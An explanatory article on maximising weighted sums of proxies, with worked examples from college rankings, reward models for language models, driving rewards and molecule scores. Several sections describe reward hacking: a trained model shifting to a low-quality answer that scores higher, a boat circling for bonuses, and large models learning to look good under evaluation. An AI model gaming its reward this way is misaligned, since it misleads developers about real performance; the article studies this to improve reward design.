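# Maximising a weighted sum of proxies: why it yields unintended solutions, and how weights and constraints limit them

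## Goals, proxies and the weighted sum

A weighted sum of proxies is a score that stands in for something too complicated to measure directly. Its designer picks quantities that are easy to measure, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds the results. Lenders use such scores to assess borrowers, magazines to rank colleges, engineers to compare designs, social media companies to order posts and AI developers to train language models. The score often works well as a rough summary, but maximising it is riskier because the highest-scoring outcome may be one that nobody wanted.

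Suppose a magazine ranks colleges. Its editors' goal, meaning what they actually want, is to show applicants which colleges do most for their students. In theory, a goal can be modelled as a true utility function U, which gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is. But nobody can write U down for a college, because it depends on too many attributes, the features of an outcome that matter to the goal. These include good teaching, time with professors, fees, friendships and what becomes of graduates ten years on. The editors therefore settle for fields, the measured quantities that enter the score. The newsletter Experimental History mentions three from the American rankings: the average score on the SAT admissions test, the share of classes with fewer than 20 students, and the share of former students who donate.

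A proxy is any measurable stand-in for the goal, whether one field or a whole score. With fields x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the score is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and each weight sets the rate at which its field trades against the others. Suppose the editors put every field on a scale from 0 to 100 and choose weights of 0.5 for test results, 0.3 for small classes and 0.2 for donations. A college with 70, 40 and 20 on the three fields scores 35 + 12 + 4 = 51.

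Now suppose the college's managers want a better rank. They become the optimiser, which is any process that searches for outcomes with a high score, from a piece of software to an organisation. Their feasible set F contains every outcome they can reach with their money, staff and rules, and their problem is to find the x in F with the largest S(x). Suppose the budget allows one of three plans. Hiring teachers would lift the share of small classes from 40 to 50 and the score to 54. Paying new students to retake the SAT would lift test results from 70 to 74 and the score to 53. Capping every class of 20 or 25 at 19, and sending the leftover students to large lectures, would lift the share of small classes to 65 and the score to 58.5.

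The cap scores highest, although students in the lectures see less of their professors than before. The numbers in this example are invented, but Experimental History reports that colleges have capped classes at 19, that Baylor University paid first-year students to retake the test, and that some colleges begged alumni for tiny sums, because someone who gives one dollar still counts as a donor. Optimisation pressure is how far such a search moves from ordinary outcomes towards the highest-scoring ones. A college with a department for raising its rank applies much more of it than one that checks its rank once a year.

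Economists and social scientists described this pattern in the 1970s. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, noticed that the measure of money a central bank had chosen to guide policy was almost always the one whose relation to the economy broke down most. He recalls in *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997) that he made the point in a "jocular footnote". The 1975 wording of Goodhart's law, given in full in *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999), is that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an article about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, adds that heavy use of an indicator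 in decisions also corrupts the activity it monitors.

### Three answers and one score

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example from economics that is small enough to check by hand. A language model can give three answers to the same question. Developers often train such a model with a reward model, a second model that predicts human judgements, and use its prediction as the score. In the example, the score has two parts. True quality, the probability that the answer is acceptable, has a weight of 0.6. A spurious feature, which people happened to favour in the training data although it does nothing for the user, has a weight of 0.4. Gans doesn't name the feature, but it could be a confident tone.

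| Answer | Share before training | True quality | Spurious feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.24 + 0.40 = 0.64 |

Answer C has the lowest quality of the three but the highest score. This hardly matters before training, because C turns up only once in fifty answers and average quality is 0.743. A developer who tested the score on a sample of ordinary answers would be pleased to find a correlation of about 0.88 between score and quality.

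Training then changes how often each answer appears. The standard method maximises the average score minus a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from the model's original behaviour. The solution multiplies each answer's original share by e^(S/λ) and rescales the shares so that they sum to one. A large λ leaves the model nearly unchanged, and lowering it increases the optimisation pressure. Gans shows that as λ approaches zero, C replaces the other two answers and average quality falls to 0.4. The same formula also gives the shares at intermediate values of λ.

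| λ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| towards 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Quality rises at first, because the largest gains in score come from replacing B with A, and the score is right to rank A above B. Quality peaks at about 0.86. After that, the only gain left is the 0.02 from replacing A with C, and the method makes that replacement too. Once λ is below roughly 0.008, the model gives worse answers on average than it did before any training. The average score still goes up in every row, so a developer who watched only that column would see steady progress.

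Few real scores are as good as the one in this example, where true quality is itself one of the fields, measured without error and given the larger of the two weights. But Gans chose the numbers to make the point, so they prove that this can happen, not how often it does. The result also depends on a narrow margin. With weights of 0.62 and 0.38, A scores 0.634 and C 0.628, so the best answer wins. But whether a set of weights is good enough depends on which answers the optimiser can reach. If the model could also produce a fourth answer, with quality 0.45 and a spurious feature of 1.0, that answer would score 0.659 under the corrected weights and win.

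### Three faults of a score

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth distinguishes several ways a proxy can depart from the true utility function. The distinction applies directly to weighted sums, where it separates three faults: wrong weights, missing attributes, and fields that only correlate with what matters.

A score can include the right measurements but give them the wrong weights. In Neth's illustration, true utility is αx + βy, but nobody knows α and β, so people use the plain sum x + y. As another example, suppose the magazine ranks colleges only on test results and small classes, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, when the weights that match what students gain are 0.4 and 0.6. A college that gets 90 for tests and 40 for small classes scores 80 and beats a college with 70 and 80, which scores 72. Under the right weights, the first college scores 60 and the second scores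 76, so the order flips. Because the measurements are accurate, the editors can fix the ranking by changing the two weights, without collecting new data.

Missing attributes are harder to deal with. Neth calls a score that covers only some of what matters a subset proxy, and gives limits on measurement as the main reason people use one: health depends on many things, most of them awkward to measure, and a step count is easy. The magazine's score has no field for fees. Two colleges with identical fields therefore get identical scores whatever the weights are, even if one charges twice as much as the other, and a college that raises its fees to pay for smaller classes climbs the ranking. Reweighting cannot fix this, because the score contains nothing about fees to reweight. (Neth goes on to argue that, under plausible conditions, maximising a subset proxy eventually makes things worse than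 they were at the start.)

The remaining fault concerns fields that do not matter in themselves. Neth describes someone who cares only about x but uses y, believing that the two go together. The rate at which former students donate is one such field. Graduates who were happy at college give more, so the rate indicates happiness as long as colleges do not try to raise it directly. Begging for one-dollar gifts raises the rate without making any graduate happier. Steele notes that Goodhart's law is about genuine regularities, which hold under the institutions of the time, and that it would be much less interesting if it covered only statistical flukes. Such a correlation can fail under pressure through several mechanisms, including deliberate gaming.

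For gaming, at least, simple algebra shows how the damage depends on the weights. Suppose a college can inflate a field by an amount m. This adds wm to its score, where w is the field's weight, and takes effort of ½cm², measured in the same units, where c is a constant. Effort therefore rises faster than the gain as m grows. The gain minus the effort is largest at m = w/c. The score then overstates the college by w²/c on that field, so doubling a weight quadruples the overstatement. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) apply this kind of analysis to prediction models that are trained on accurate data before people start manipulating the fields. When effort takes this quadratic form, they find a bias proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That gives a reason to use ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large squared weights when fitting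 a model. They also warn that the standard penalties are wrong if the effort depends on the percentage by which people inflate a field.

One score can have all these faults at once, and the distinction between them is not always clear. The spurious feature in the three-answer example can also be described as a field with the wrong weight, since its correct weight is zero. But that description helps only someone who can see the feature separately, and a real reward model gives one number per answer without showing how much of it comes from a confident tone. Where a correlated field is the only evidence available, as donations might be for the happiness of graduates, setting its weight to zero also discards information that was useful until people began to target the field.

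### Unintended solutions and failed searches

*Goodhart's Law and AI* (2026), a TDWI trade article, retells two often-cited cases from AI research. In a simulated boat race, a program learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. A robot trained to move quickly learned to make itself very tall and fall over, which covered distance faster than it could walk. In both cases the optimiser worked correctly but produced an unintended solution, one that satisfies the score as written. Neth quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares such cases to the genie in the lamp: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

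If the boat instead hits the wall at the first bend and earns nothing, the optimiser has failed to maximise the score, and more training or a better algorithm may well help. The two failures can look alike because the boat does not finish in either case. One way to tell them apart is to compare the score of the intended outcome with the score of what the optimiser produced. If the intended outcome scores higher, the search is at fault. If it scores lower, the scoring is at fault, and a better optimiser will only find the bad outcome more reliably.

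In the three-answer example, the score is faulty because it gives C 0.64 and A, the best answer, only 0.62. An optimiser too weak to find C would return A, so the user would get the best answer even though the optimiser had failed to maximise the score. A faulty score can go unnoticed for years in this way, until somebody installs a stronger optimiser.

AI researchers use "reward hacking" to mean the harmful kind of unintended solution, which raises the reward used in training while doing worse by the goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), defines a proxy gap as the true value of an answer minus its score. The size of the gap alone is a poor guide to danger. The gap is 0.9 − 0.62 = 0.28 for answer A and 0.4 − 0.64 = −0.24 for answer C, so the harmless answer, A, has the larger gap. The survey also calls a reward misspecified when the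 score fails to keep outcomes in their true order, which is a more useful test. The order here is A, B, C by quality but C, A, B by score.

Checking that order requires someone to know which outcomes are better, and with language models this is often the hard part. A boat going in circles is easy to spot, but Wang and colleagues note that large models seldom collapse so visibly and instead learn to look good under evaluation without doing what the developers wanted.

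## What the weights say about trade-offs

The ratio of two weights is a rate of exchange between their fields. The college magazine gives test results a weight of 0.5 and donations a weight of 0.2, so a college that loses one point on tests keeps its score if it gains 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 points on donations. Only the ratios matter, since doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, take these ratios to state how important each field is supposed to be. By choosing these weights, the editors have accepted 2.5 points of donations as making up for a point on tests, though they may never have considered that trade-off.

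The exchange rate also depends on the units. If a driving score gives one point per kilometre and subtracts 100 points for a collision, a collision cancels out 100 km of progress. If an engineer then switches the distance field to metres without changing the weight, a collision cancels out only 100 metres. Published scores contain equally odd exchange rates. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines a 2017 score that came with the driving simulator CARLA. It adds one point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the damage from a collision, on a scale where 1 is a total wreck. A total wreck therefore cancels out 0.02 millimetres of progress.

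### Equal weights, unequal influence

A field can also dominate a ranking because its values vary more than those of the other fields. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who rates lecturers on publications, teaching and administration, with a weight of one third on each. The fields are uncorrelated, and publications have a variance of 7 while the other two each have a variance of 1. The score therefore has a variance of (7 + 1 + 1)/9 = 1, of which publications account for 7/9, or 78%, and each of the other fields for 11%. (The paper prints 1.6% for the smaller share, apparently an arithmetic slip.) A point of teaching still makes up for a point of publications, but lecturers typically differ from the average by about 2.6 points in publications and only 1 point in teaching, so publications largely determine the ranking.

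One fix is to standardise each field by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. All fields then vary equally, but the exchange rate changes, so that a point of publications is now worth only 0.38 points of teaching. The rate also changes whenever the staff does. If the most prolific researcher leaves, the spread of publications shrinks and each remaining publication counts for more. That may be acceptable in a ranking of lecturers, but for cars it would make the penalty for a collision depend on how much crash records varied across the fleet, which has nothing to do with how bad a collision is. Most makers of indices instead rescale each field so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, which equalises the ranges but not the variances.

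Even after standardising, correlations between fields can make their influence on the score differ from their weights. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 in the dean's example, and publications are unrelated to both, the squared correlation with the score is 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications. By this measure, teaching counts almost three times as much as publications. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) describes such effects as "unknown implicit weights". When Paruolo and colleagues checked six real indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, the stated weights rarely matched the fields' influence. In most cases, the correlations meant that no set of non-negative weights could have produced the importance the makers had announced.

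The spread of each reward also matters in training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way of training language models, has the model write several answers to each question, adds up the rewards for each answer, and pushes the model towards answers with above-average totals. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the training signal is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two equally weighted rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the second.

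They then trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. In the example they print, the model returned a simplified English sentence instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. Over the whole test set, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and a judge model preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 36% of the time. Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation before adding raised that preference rate to 69%, with accuracy at 0.66 and readability at 0.69. The readability measure still gave nearly full marks to English text, but rescaling reduced how much the model gained by exploiting that fault.

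Changing a weight sometimes has almost no effect. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems, giving one point for a correct answer and one point for staying under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). They then lowered the weight on length to make the model put correctness first. At weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong answers on a set of competition problems changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It clearly rose only at 0.25. They attribute this to the length limit being much easier to satisfy than correctness.

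The exchange rate between length and correctness may be another reason. In a plain sum with a weight of w on length, running over the limit raises the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than w. At a weight of 0.5, the extra reasoning has to add more than 50 percentage points, which is probably possible on few problems. At 0.25, it has to add only more than 25. A designer who stopped at 0.5 might have concluded that the weight had no effect.

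### Two tests for a driving reward

Checking whether a score ranks outcomes correctly is easier for driving than for most tasks, because people agree on some of the comparisons. Nearly everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it on a trip that is certain to end in a crash.

Knox and colleagues used such comparisons to check published driving rewards. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning, which gives a policy a reward at every time step and trains it to increase the total. They studied 10 of these papers closely and asked the researchers for details missing from the text. They could make the comparison for nine of the 10 rewards, but not for the tenth, because a collision seemed to be impossible in that paper's task.

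Knox and colleagues' first test compares preference orderings. The tester picks two outcomes, one of which people agree is better, calculates the total reward for each, and checks that the better outcome gets the higher total. They compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total. The table gives their estimates for five of the nine.

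| Driving reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA simulator (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL, city driving (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout driving (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Behaviour and motion planning (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Intersections with blocked views (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

Only the last of these five passes. CIRL shows how a penalty can look severe but have little effect. The car loses 100 points for hitting another vehicle, but ten times a second it gains points equal to its speed in km/h. At 60 km/h it gains 600 points a second, so a sixth of a second of driving makes up for the collision. In the 2020 reward, the problem is instead that a parked car keeps losing points for being below its target speed until the time limit runs out.

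These totals are estimates because Knox and colleagues had to assume the length of many trips. They also added up the rewards without discounting later ones, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. They expect other reasonable assumptions to give the same qualitative results. One of the seven failures comes from a racing video game, and they say the safety standards of real roads should not apply to it.

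A successful trip has the highest total under all nine rewards, so a policy that could always drive safely would score lower by crashing. The wrong ordering matters when no safe trip is possible. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car stuck behind an obstacle that blocks the road. If the car loses points for every time step it waits, it may lose fewer by driving into the obstacle.

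The second test asks how much risk a reward allows. It uses a bad outcome, a safe one and a good one: here the crash, the parked car and the successful trip. Somewhere between certain failure and certain success there is a probability p of success at which driving and staying parked have the same expected total:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a trip. Knox and colleagues call this the indifference point. They convert it into kilometres per collision, which people can compare with human driving. For every crash there are p/(1 − p) successful trips plus half a trip before the crash, so the distance is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) times the length of a trip.

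For the intersection reward in the table, −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), which gives p = 0.835, or about five successful trips per crash. Each trip is about 20 metres long, so driving scores higher than staying parked even for a car that crashes every 110 metres. The reward for driving among crowds, which also passed the first test, is the strictest of the nine, with an indifference point of about 1 km per collision.

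For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far a drunk American aged 16 or 17 drives between collisions. They took the rate of police-reported crashes per kilometre for that age group, which is the highest of any, and multiplied it by 37 to allow for a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08%. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving is worthwhile for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as this teenager.

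### What a collision penalty buys

In a made-up example, a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 20 km trip. A crash ends the trip at 10 km and subtracts P points. A successful trip therefore scores 20, a parked car 0 and a crash 10 − P. With a penalty of 5, crashing scores 5 and beats staying parked, so the scoring rule fails the first test. It passes with any penalty above 10.

For the second test, setting 20p + (1 − p)(10 − P) equal to 0 gives p/(1 − p) = (P − 10)/20. The distance per collision is then ((P − 10)/20 + 0.5) × 20, which simplifies to P. The same result follows more directly from the fact that a car that drives D kilometres per collision earns D points and loses P, so it breaks even when D = P.

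| Penalty | Score for the crash | Driving beats parking if the car has |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | any record, even a crash on every trip |
| 20 | −10 | less than one collision per 20 km |
| 100 | −90 | less than one collision per 100 km |
| 1,000,000 | −999,990 | less than one collision per million km |

If each kilometre earns one point, a penalty of 100 per collision is lenient. Driving scores as well as parking for a car that crashes every 100 km, which would mean several crashes a week in ordinary use as a taxi. To make parking the better choice for any car with more than one collision per million kilometres, the penalty has to be about a million. The distance per collision at which driving and parking score equally is only a minimum, because a policy that maximises the score will still avoid further collisions when doing so loses few points. But the designer can use it to work out which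 cars would score higher by driving than by parking.

One objection to a penalty of a million is that the car may never learn to drive. Early in training, a policy might hit something every kilometre. Even with a penalty of 100, it would then lose 99 points per kilometre on average, so it would do better by standing still and would get no practice. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that policies trained with only penalties and no reward for progress ended up at close to zero speed, though the missing reward makes this a slightly different problem. Another reward, with weights of 0.5 on abrupt movements and 5 on collisions, produced comfortable but often overly cautious driving, which fits the objection well.

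Knox and colleagues reply that a policy which refuses to drive under these conditions is behaving correctly, because it is not yet safe enough. They see this as a training problem and want designers to solve it without changing the reward's standard of safety. A designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or can fix the true collision penalty in advance, begin training with a much smaller one, and raise it in steps to the true value as the policy improves. The second method lets the policy practise while the penalty is small, and the final reward still gives collisions the right weight relative to its other terms.

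This answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues do not test it and leave a demonstration to later research. A penalty of a million also creates a practical problem, even with a schedule. Near the end of training, collisions are so rare that the policy needs millions of simulated kilometres to learn from them. Some researchers avoid the exchange rate by imposing a hard limit on risk.

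### How designers choose the weights

All 8 teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards said they wrote down a linear sum, trained a policy, watched it drive, and adjusted the weights or the fields until they were satisfied with the result. This trial and error can hide a change in how the reward trades one goal against another. A designer who cuts the collision penalty because the car won't move has solved a training problem, but has also reduced the number of kilometres it takes to offset a collision.

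Weights found in this way also suit the conditions they were tuned under. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer than the trial versions, so it can reach high-scoring outcomes that never came up during tuning. They accept tuning by observation when the behaviour teaches designers something new about what they want, or when designers are adjusting temporary rewards meant only to help the policy learn.

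Few designers keep such temporary rewards separate. At least 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, which means they rewarded behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Overlapping fields can also distort the weights. If one field penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, the score counts damage to the car twice, and neither weight alone shows the full penalty.

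Reviews of driving rewards since 2024 suggest that practice has changed little. Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed add up the fields without any weights, which amounts to giving every field a weight of 1 in whatever units it has. Other papers tune the weights by hand, and the reviewers note a lack of intuitive guidelines for doing so. They add that a collision penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of all the other terms. The only method they found for validating a reward was the set of manual checks by Knox and colleagues, which they consider hard to carry out for complex driving.

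*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also reports that weighted sums are still the norm and that weights set by hand carry over poorly from one driving task to another. Some teams infer the weights from recordings of expert drivers or use software to search for better ones, but the survey finds that this often brings limited gains because policies may still favour the fields with the largest numbers. It also describes newer systems in which a language model writes and revises the reward, and one that mainly rewards completing the route and responds to violations by ending the trip or scaling down the reward. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use CARLA. Collisions, speed and distance from the lane centre are among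 the most common reward terms. The review sorts the terms by purpose and by how often the car receives them, but does not give the weights.

Exact weights matter less in some other tasks. In simulations of human arm movements, *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) found that distance weights spanning three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference, as long as the score contained no penalty for effort. With such a penalty, too large a weight on effort could make the simulated person fail the task. This makes sense, because the ratio between two weights only matters when the optimiser has to give up some of one quantity to get more of the other. Driving constantly involves this trade-off, because a car has to take risks to make progress.

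Better weights may also fail to fix a bad reward. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a study of a racing game, tuned the weights of two rewards that had performed poorly so that they agreed as closely as possible with rewards that had performed well. It concluded that such tuning "is not always sufficient".

Knox and colleagues propose expressing every field in money, so that designers can add the fields without separate weights. The score would be the expected change in net profit for everyone affected by a trip. Some of the prices already exist. Agencies price small reductions in the risk of death using the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation set at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel were worth one dollar, a fatal crash would cancel out the value of 11.6 million km of travel.

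Other weights are harder to set. Breaking the law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another. It is also unclear how to measure a passenger's fright when the car brakes late. Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had used a score of this kind to train a driving policy.

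## Why a linear sum pushes towards extremes

Weights that look reasonable can still produce a lopsided result, because a weighted sum trades one field for another at the same rate however much of each there already is. Suppose a college has ten staff hours a week to divide between tutoring and careers advice, and a ranking gives it 0.50 points per hour of tutoring and 0.51 per hour of advice. An even split scores 5.05. Each hour moved from tutoring to advice adds 0.01 points, so the highest score, 5.1, comes from ten hours of advice and no tutoring. If the ranking's editors lower the weight on advice to 0.49, the highest score comes from ten hours of tutoring instead.

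The same thing happens with any number of fields if the optimiser's limits are also linear, such as a fixed budget or a fixed number of hours. The feasible set then has flat sides that meet at corners. Along any straight line through the set, a weighted sum rises steadily, falls steadily or stays level. An optimiser that starts in the middle can therefore move to a side, then along it to an edge, and along the edge to a corner, without ever lowering the sum. No point scores higher than the best corner, though others may tie with it. At most corners the optimiser neglects nearly every field. With twenty fields and one budget, at the best corner the whole budget goes into a single field. With three such limits, no corner has more than three fields above zero.

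Economists call such a result a corner solution. It suits perfect substitutes, goods that people would always trade for each other at the same rate, as they might two brands of bottled water. Tutoring and careers advice aren't perfect substitutes, because a student's tenth hour of either usually helps less than the first.

### The cost of a wrong weight under diminishing returns

A logarithm is a simple way to model diminishing returns. The slope of ln x is 1/x, so an extra minute is worth a tenth as much after ten hours as after one. Suppose the college's goal is U = 0.5 ln x + 0.5 ln y, where x and y are the hours spent on tutoring and advice. The best split of ten hours is five each. Suppose the proxy has the same form but the wrong weights, 0.6 and 0.4. The optimiser shifts time until an extra minute of either activity adds the same amount to the score, which means 0.6/x = 0.4/y, and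 ends up with six hours of tutoring and four of advice. True utility falls from 1.609 to 1.589. This loss of 0.02 is equivalent to wasting about 12 minutes, because an even split of 9.8 hours would be just as good.

The general formula takes only a few more steps. Let p₁ to pₙ be the true weights and q₁ to qₙ the proxy's weights, each set adding up to one, and let fⱼ be the share of the budget that goes to field j. The proxy, Σ qⱼ ln fⱼ, is highest when qⱼ/fⱼ is the same for every field. Since the shares also add up to one, this means fⱼ = qⱼ. By the same reasoning, the truly best shares are fⱼ = pⱼ. The loss is the true utility of the best shares minus the true utility of the shares the proxy leads to:

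L = Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ − Σ pⱼ ln qⱼ = Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ)

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. When the errors in the weights are small, the loss is roughly proportional to their squares, so halving the errors cuts the loss to about a quarter. The table applies the formula to the ten hours, with true weights of 0.5 each.

| Proxy weights | Hours chosen | Loss | Equally good even split |
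|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 5 and 5 | 0 | 10 hours |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 6 and 4 | 0.02 | 9.8 hours |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 7.5 and 2.5 | 0.14 | 8.7 hours |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 9 and 1 | 0.51 | 6.0 hours |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 9.9 and 0.1 | 1.61 | 2.0 hours |

The loss grows without limit as a weight approaches zero, so omitting an attribute is a more serious problem than weighting it poorly. But the college can get the weights badly wrong and still do fairly well if the proxy has the right shape. With the linear proxy, weights of 0.50 and 0.51 are almost exactly right but lead to no tutoring, which is worse by this goal than any row in the table. Equal linear weights would not help, because every split would then get the same score.

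### Compromises that no weights select

A linear sum can also make a good compromise unreachable when the optimiser has to choose from a few separate options. Suppose a bus company is choosing between three designs, which score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) for comfort and range. With a weight of w on comfort and 1 − w on range, their totals are 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). The middle design beats the first only if w is below 0.4, and beats the third only if w is above 0.6, so no value of w selects it. With equal weights, it comes last with 4 points to the others' 5. It is still on the Pareto front, since neither of the other designs is at least as good on both comfort and range. Requiring every bus to score at least 3 on each would leave it as the only option.

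A fleet split evenly between the two extreme designs averages (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both fields. The company could therefore argue that it loses nothing, and it would be right if only the averages mattered, as they might for two funds in a savings account. But each passenger rides in one bus, and every bus in the mixed fleet is useless in one respect.

Engineers often try many sets of weights to map the whole Pareto front, then pick a compromise from it. This finds points on every part of the front only if the front is convex, which for scores to be maximised means that it bulges outwards. Das and Dennis (1997) give a geometric argument for this in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*. On a graph of two fields, all outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum means sliding that line outwards until it is about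 to leave the feasible set. The last point it touches can be on a bulge but never at the bottom of a dent, which is where (4, 4) lies.

They also explain why evenly spaced weights tend to give unevenly spaced points even on a convex front. The weights fix the slope of the line, so a nearly flat stretch of the front corresponds to a very narrow range of weights. For example, if the second field on the front equals 10 − a − 0.01a², where a is the first, every compromise requires a weight between 0.50 and about 0.54 on the first field. A designer who tries weights in steps of 0.1 will see the result jump from one end of the front to the other, and may conclude that nothing lies in between. The driving teams who adjusted weights by hand between training runs could easily have met this problem.

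### Maximising penalised logP

Machine-learning researchers have repeatedly maximised one particular sum while testing software that designs molecules. The score, called penalised logP, has three fields:

J = logP − SA − ring penalty

The first, logP, is the logarithm of how much more readily a molecule dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water. Researchers chose it because it affects whether a molecule could work as a drug. SA estimates how hard the molecule is to make, and the ring penalty lowers the score of molecules with rings of more than six atoms. Researchers usually normalise the terms on a database of 250,000 molecules for sale, so that the average molecule in it scores zero.

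*Guiding Deep Molecular Optimization with Genetic Exploration* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2020) lists published best scores that rise from 2.87 in 2017 to its own 31.40. Its top-scoring molecule contains a long chain of sulphur atoms, and the paper calls it "unrealistic". Nigam, Friederich and colleagues had already found such chains in *Augmenting Genetic Algorithms with Deep Neural Networks for Exploring the Chemical Space* (2019), using a program that averaged 20.72. They then built a molecule by hand using only sulphur. In the usual text notation it is the letter S repeated 81 times, the greatest length their program allowed. It scored 31.79, higher than any program listed in either paper.

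The standard software estimates logP by adding a contribution from each atom, so the estimate can grow as long as the molecule does. *Optimization of Molecules via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the best policy for logP as "adding carbon atoms wherever possible". A chain incurs no ring penalty because it has no rings, and the SA score ranges only from 1 to 10 before normalisation, so it can't offset a logP term with no upper limit. The cap on size eventually stops the growth. In *TRACE* (2026), which allowed at most 60 atoms other than hydrogen, the best molecules from the two leading programs averaged 59.2 and 59.8 such atoms.

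Ahn and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning, genetic algorithms and a method that searches a neural network's internal map of molecules had all produced the chains, so a weakness in one search method cannot account for them. The early programs scored lower largely because they were trained to imitate known molecules. Nigam and colleagues generated 50,000 random molecules, and the best scored about 6.2, higher than six of the seven earlier programs of this kind in their comparison. Much of the later progress on the benchmark therefore consisted of moving further from anything a chemist would recognise.

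Chemists have several reasons to reject the results. A drug usually has to dissolve in both water and fat, and a common rule of thumb for drugs taken by mouth limits logP to 5. Above that, raising logP makes a molecule less useful but still increases the score at the same rate. Ahn and colleagues add that generated molecules may be chemically reactive or hard to make. *Graph Convolutional Policy Network for Goal-Directed Molecular Graph Generation* (2018) suggests instead that the estimates are probably wrong for such strange molecules, because researchers fitted the formulas to ordinary ones. Both explanations can be true, but they call for different repairs. If the estimate of logP is accurate and too much logP is harmful, the score needs a different shape. If the estimate is wrong, a different shape helps only by keeping the search close to molecules for which the estimate works.

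Nigam and colleagues instead set target values for the same three quantities, with logP targets anywhere from −5 to 10, and had their program minimise the sum of the squared distances from the targets. Overshooting a target then raised the sum as much as undershooting it by the same amount, so adding more and more atoms no longer improved the result. In 90% of 250 runs with randomly chosen targets, the program found a molecule with a total squared distance below 1. This method requires someone to know the right targets, not just that more logP is better.

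*TRACE* still reports penalised logP, but only as a diagnostic, separate from its main results. Larger molecules tended to score higher under both programs, with rank correlations between size and score of 0.63 and 0.84. The higher-scoring program produced long oily chains and, in some runs, odd phosphorus-rich structures.

### When an extreme is the right answer

Extreme results are not always mistakes. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* that some behaviour that looks like a textbook failure is what the designer should want. He imagines a robot that can stand on a left square or a right square, with a worthless square in between. Only one of the two outer squares is valuable, and the robot cannot find out which. If it judges the left square slightly more likely to be the valuable one, its best policy is to go left and stay there for ever.

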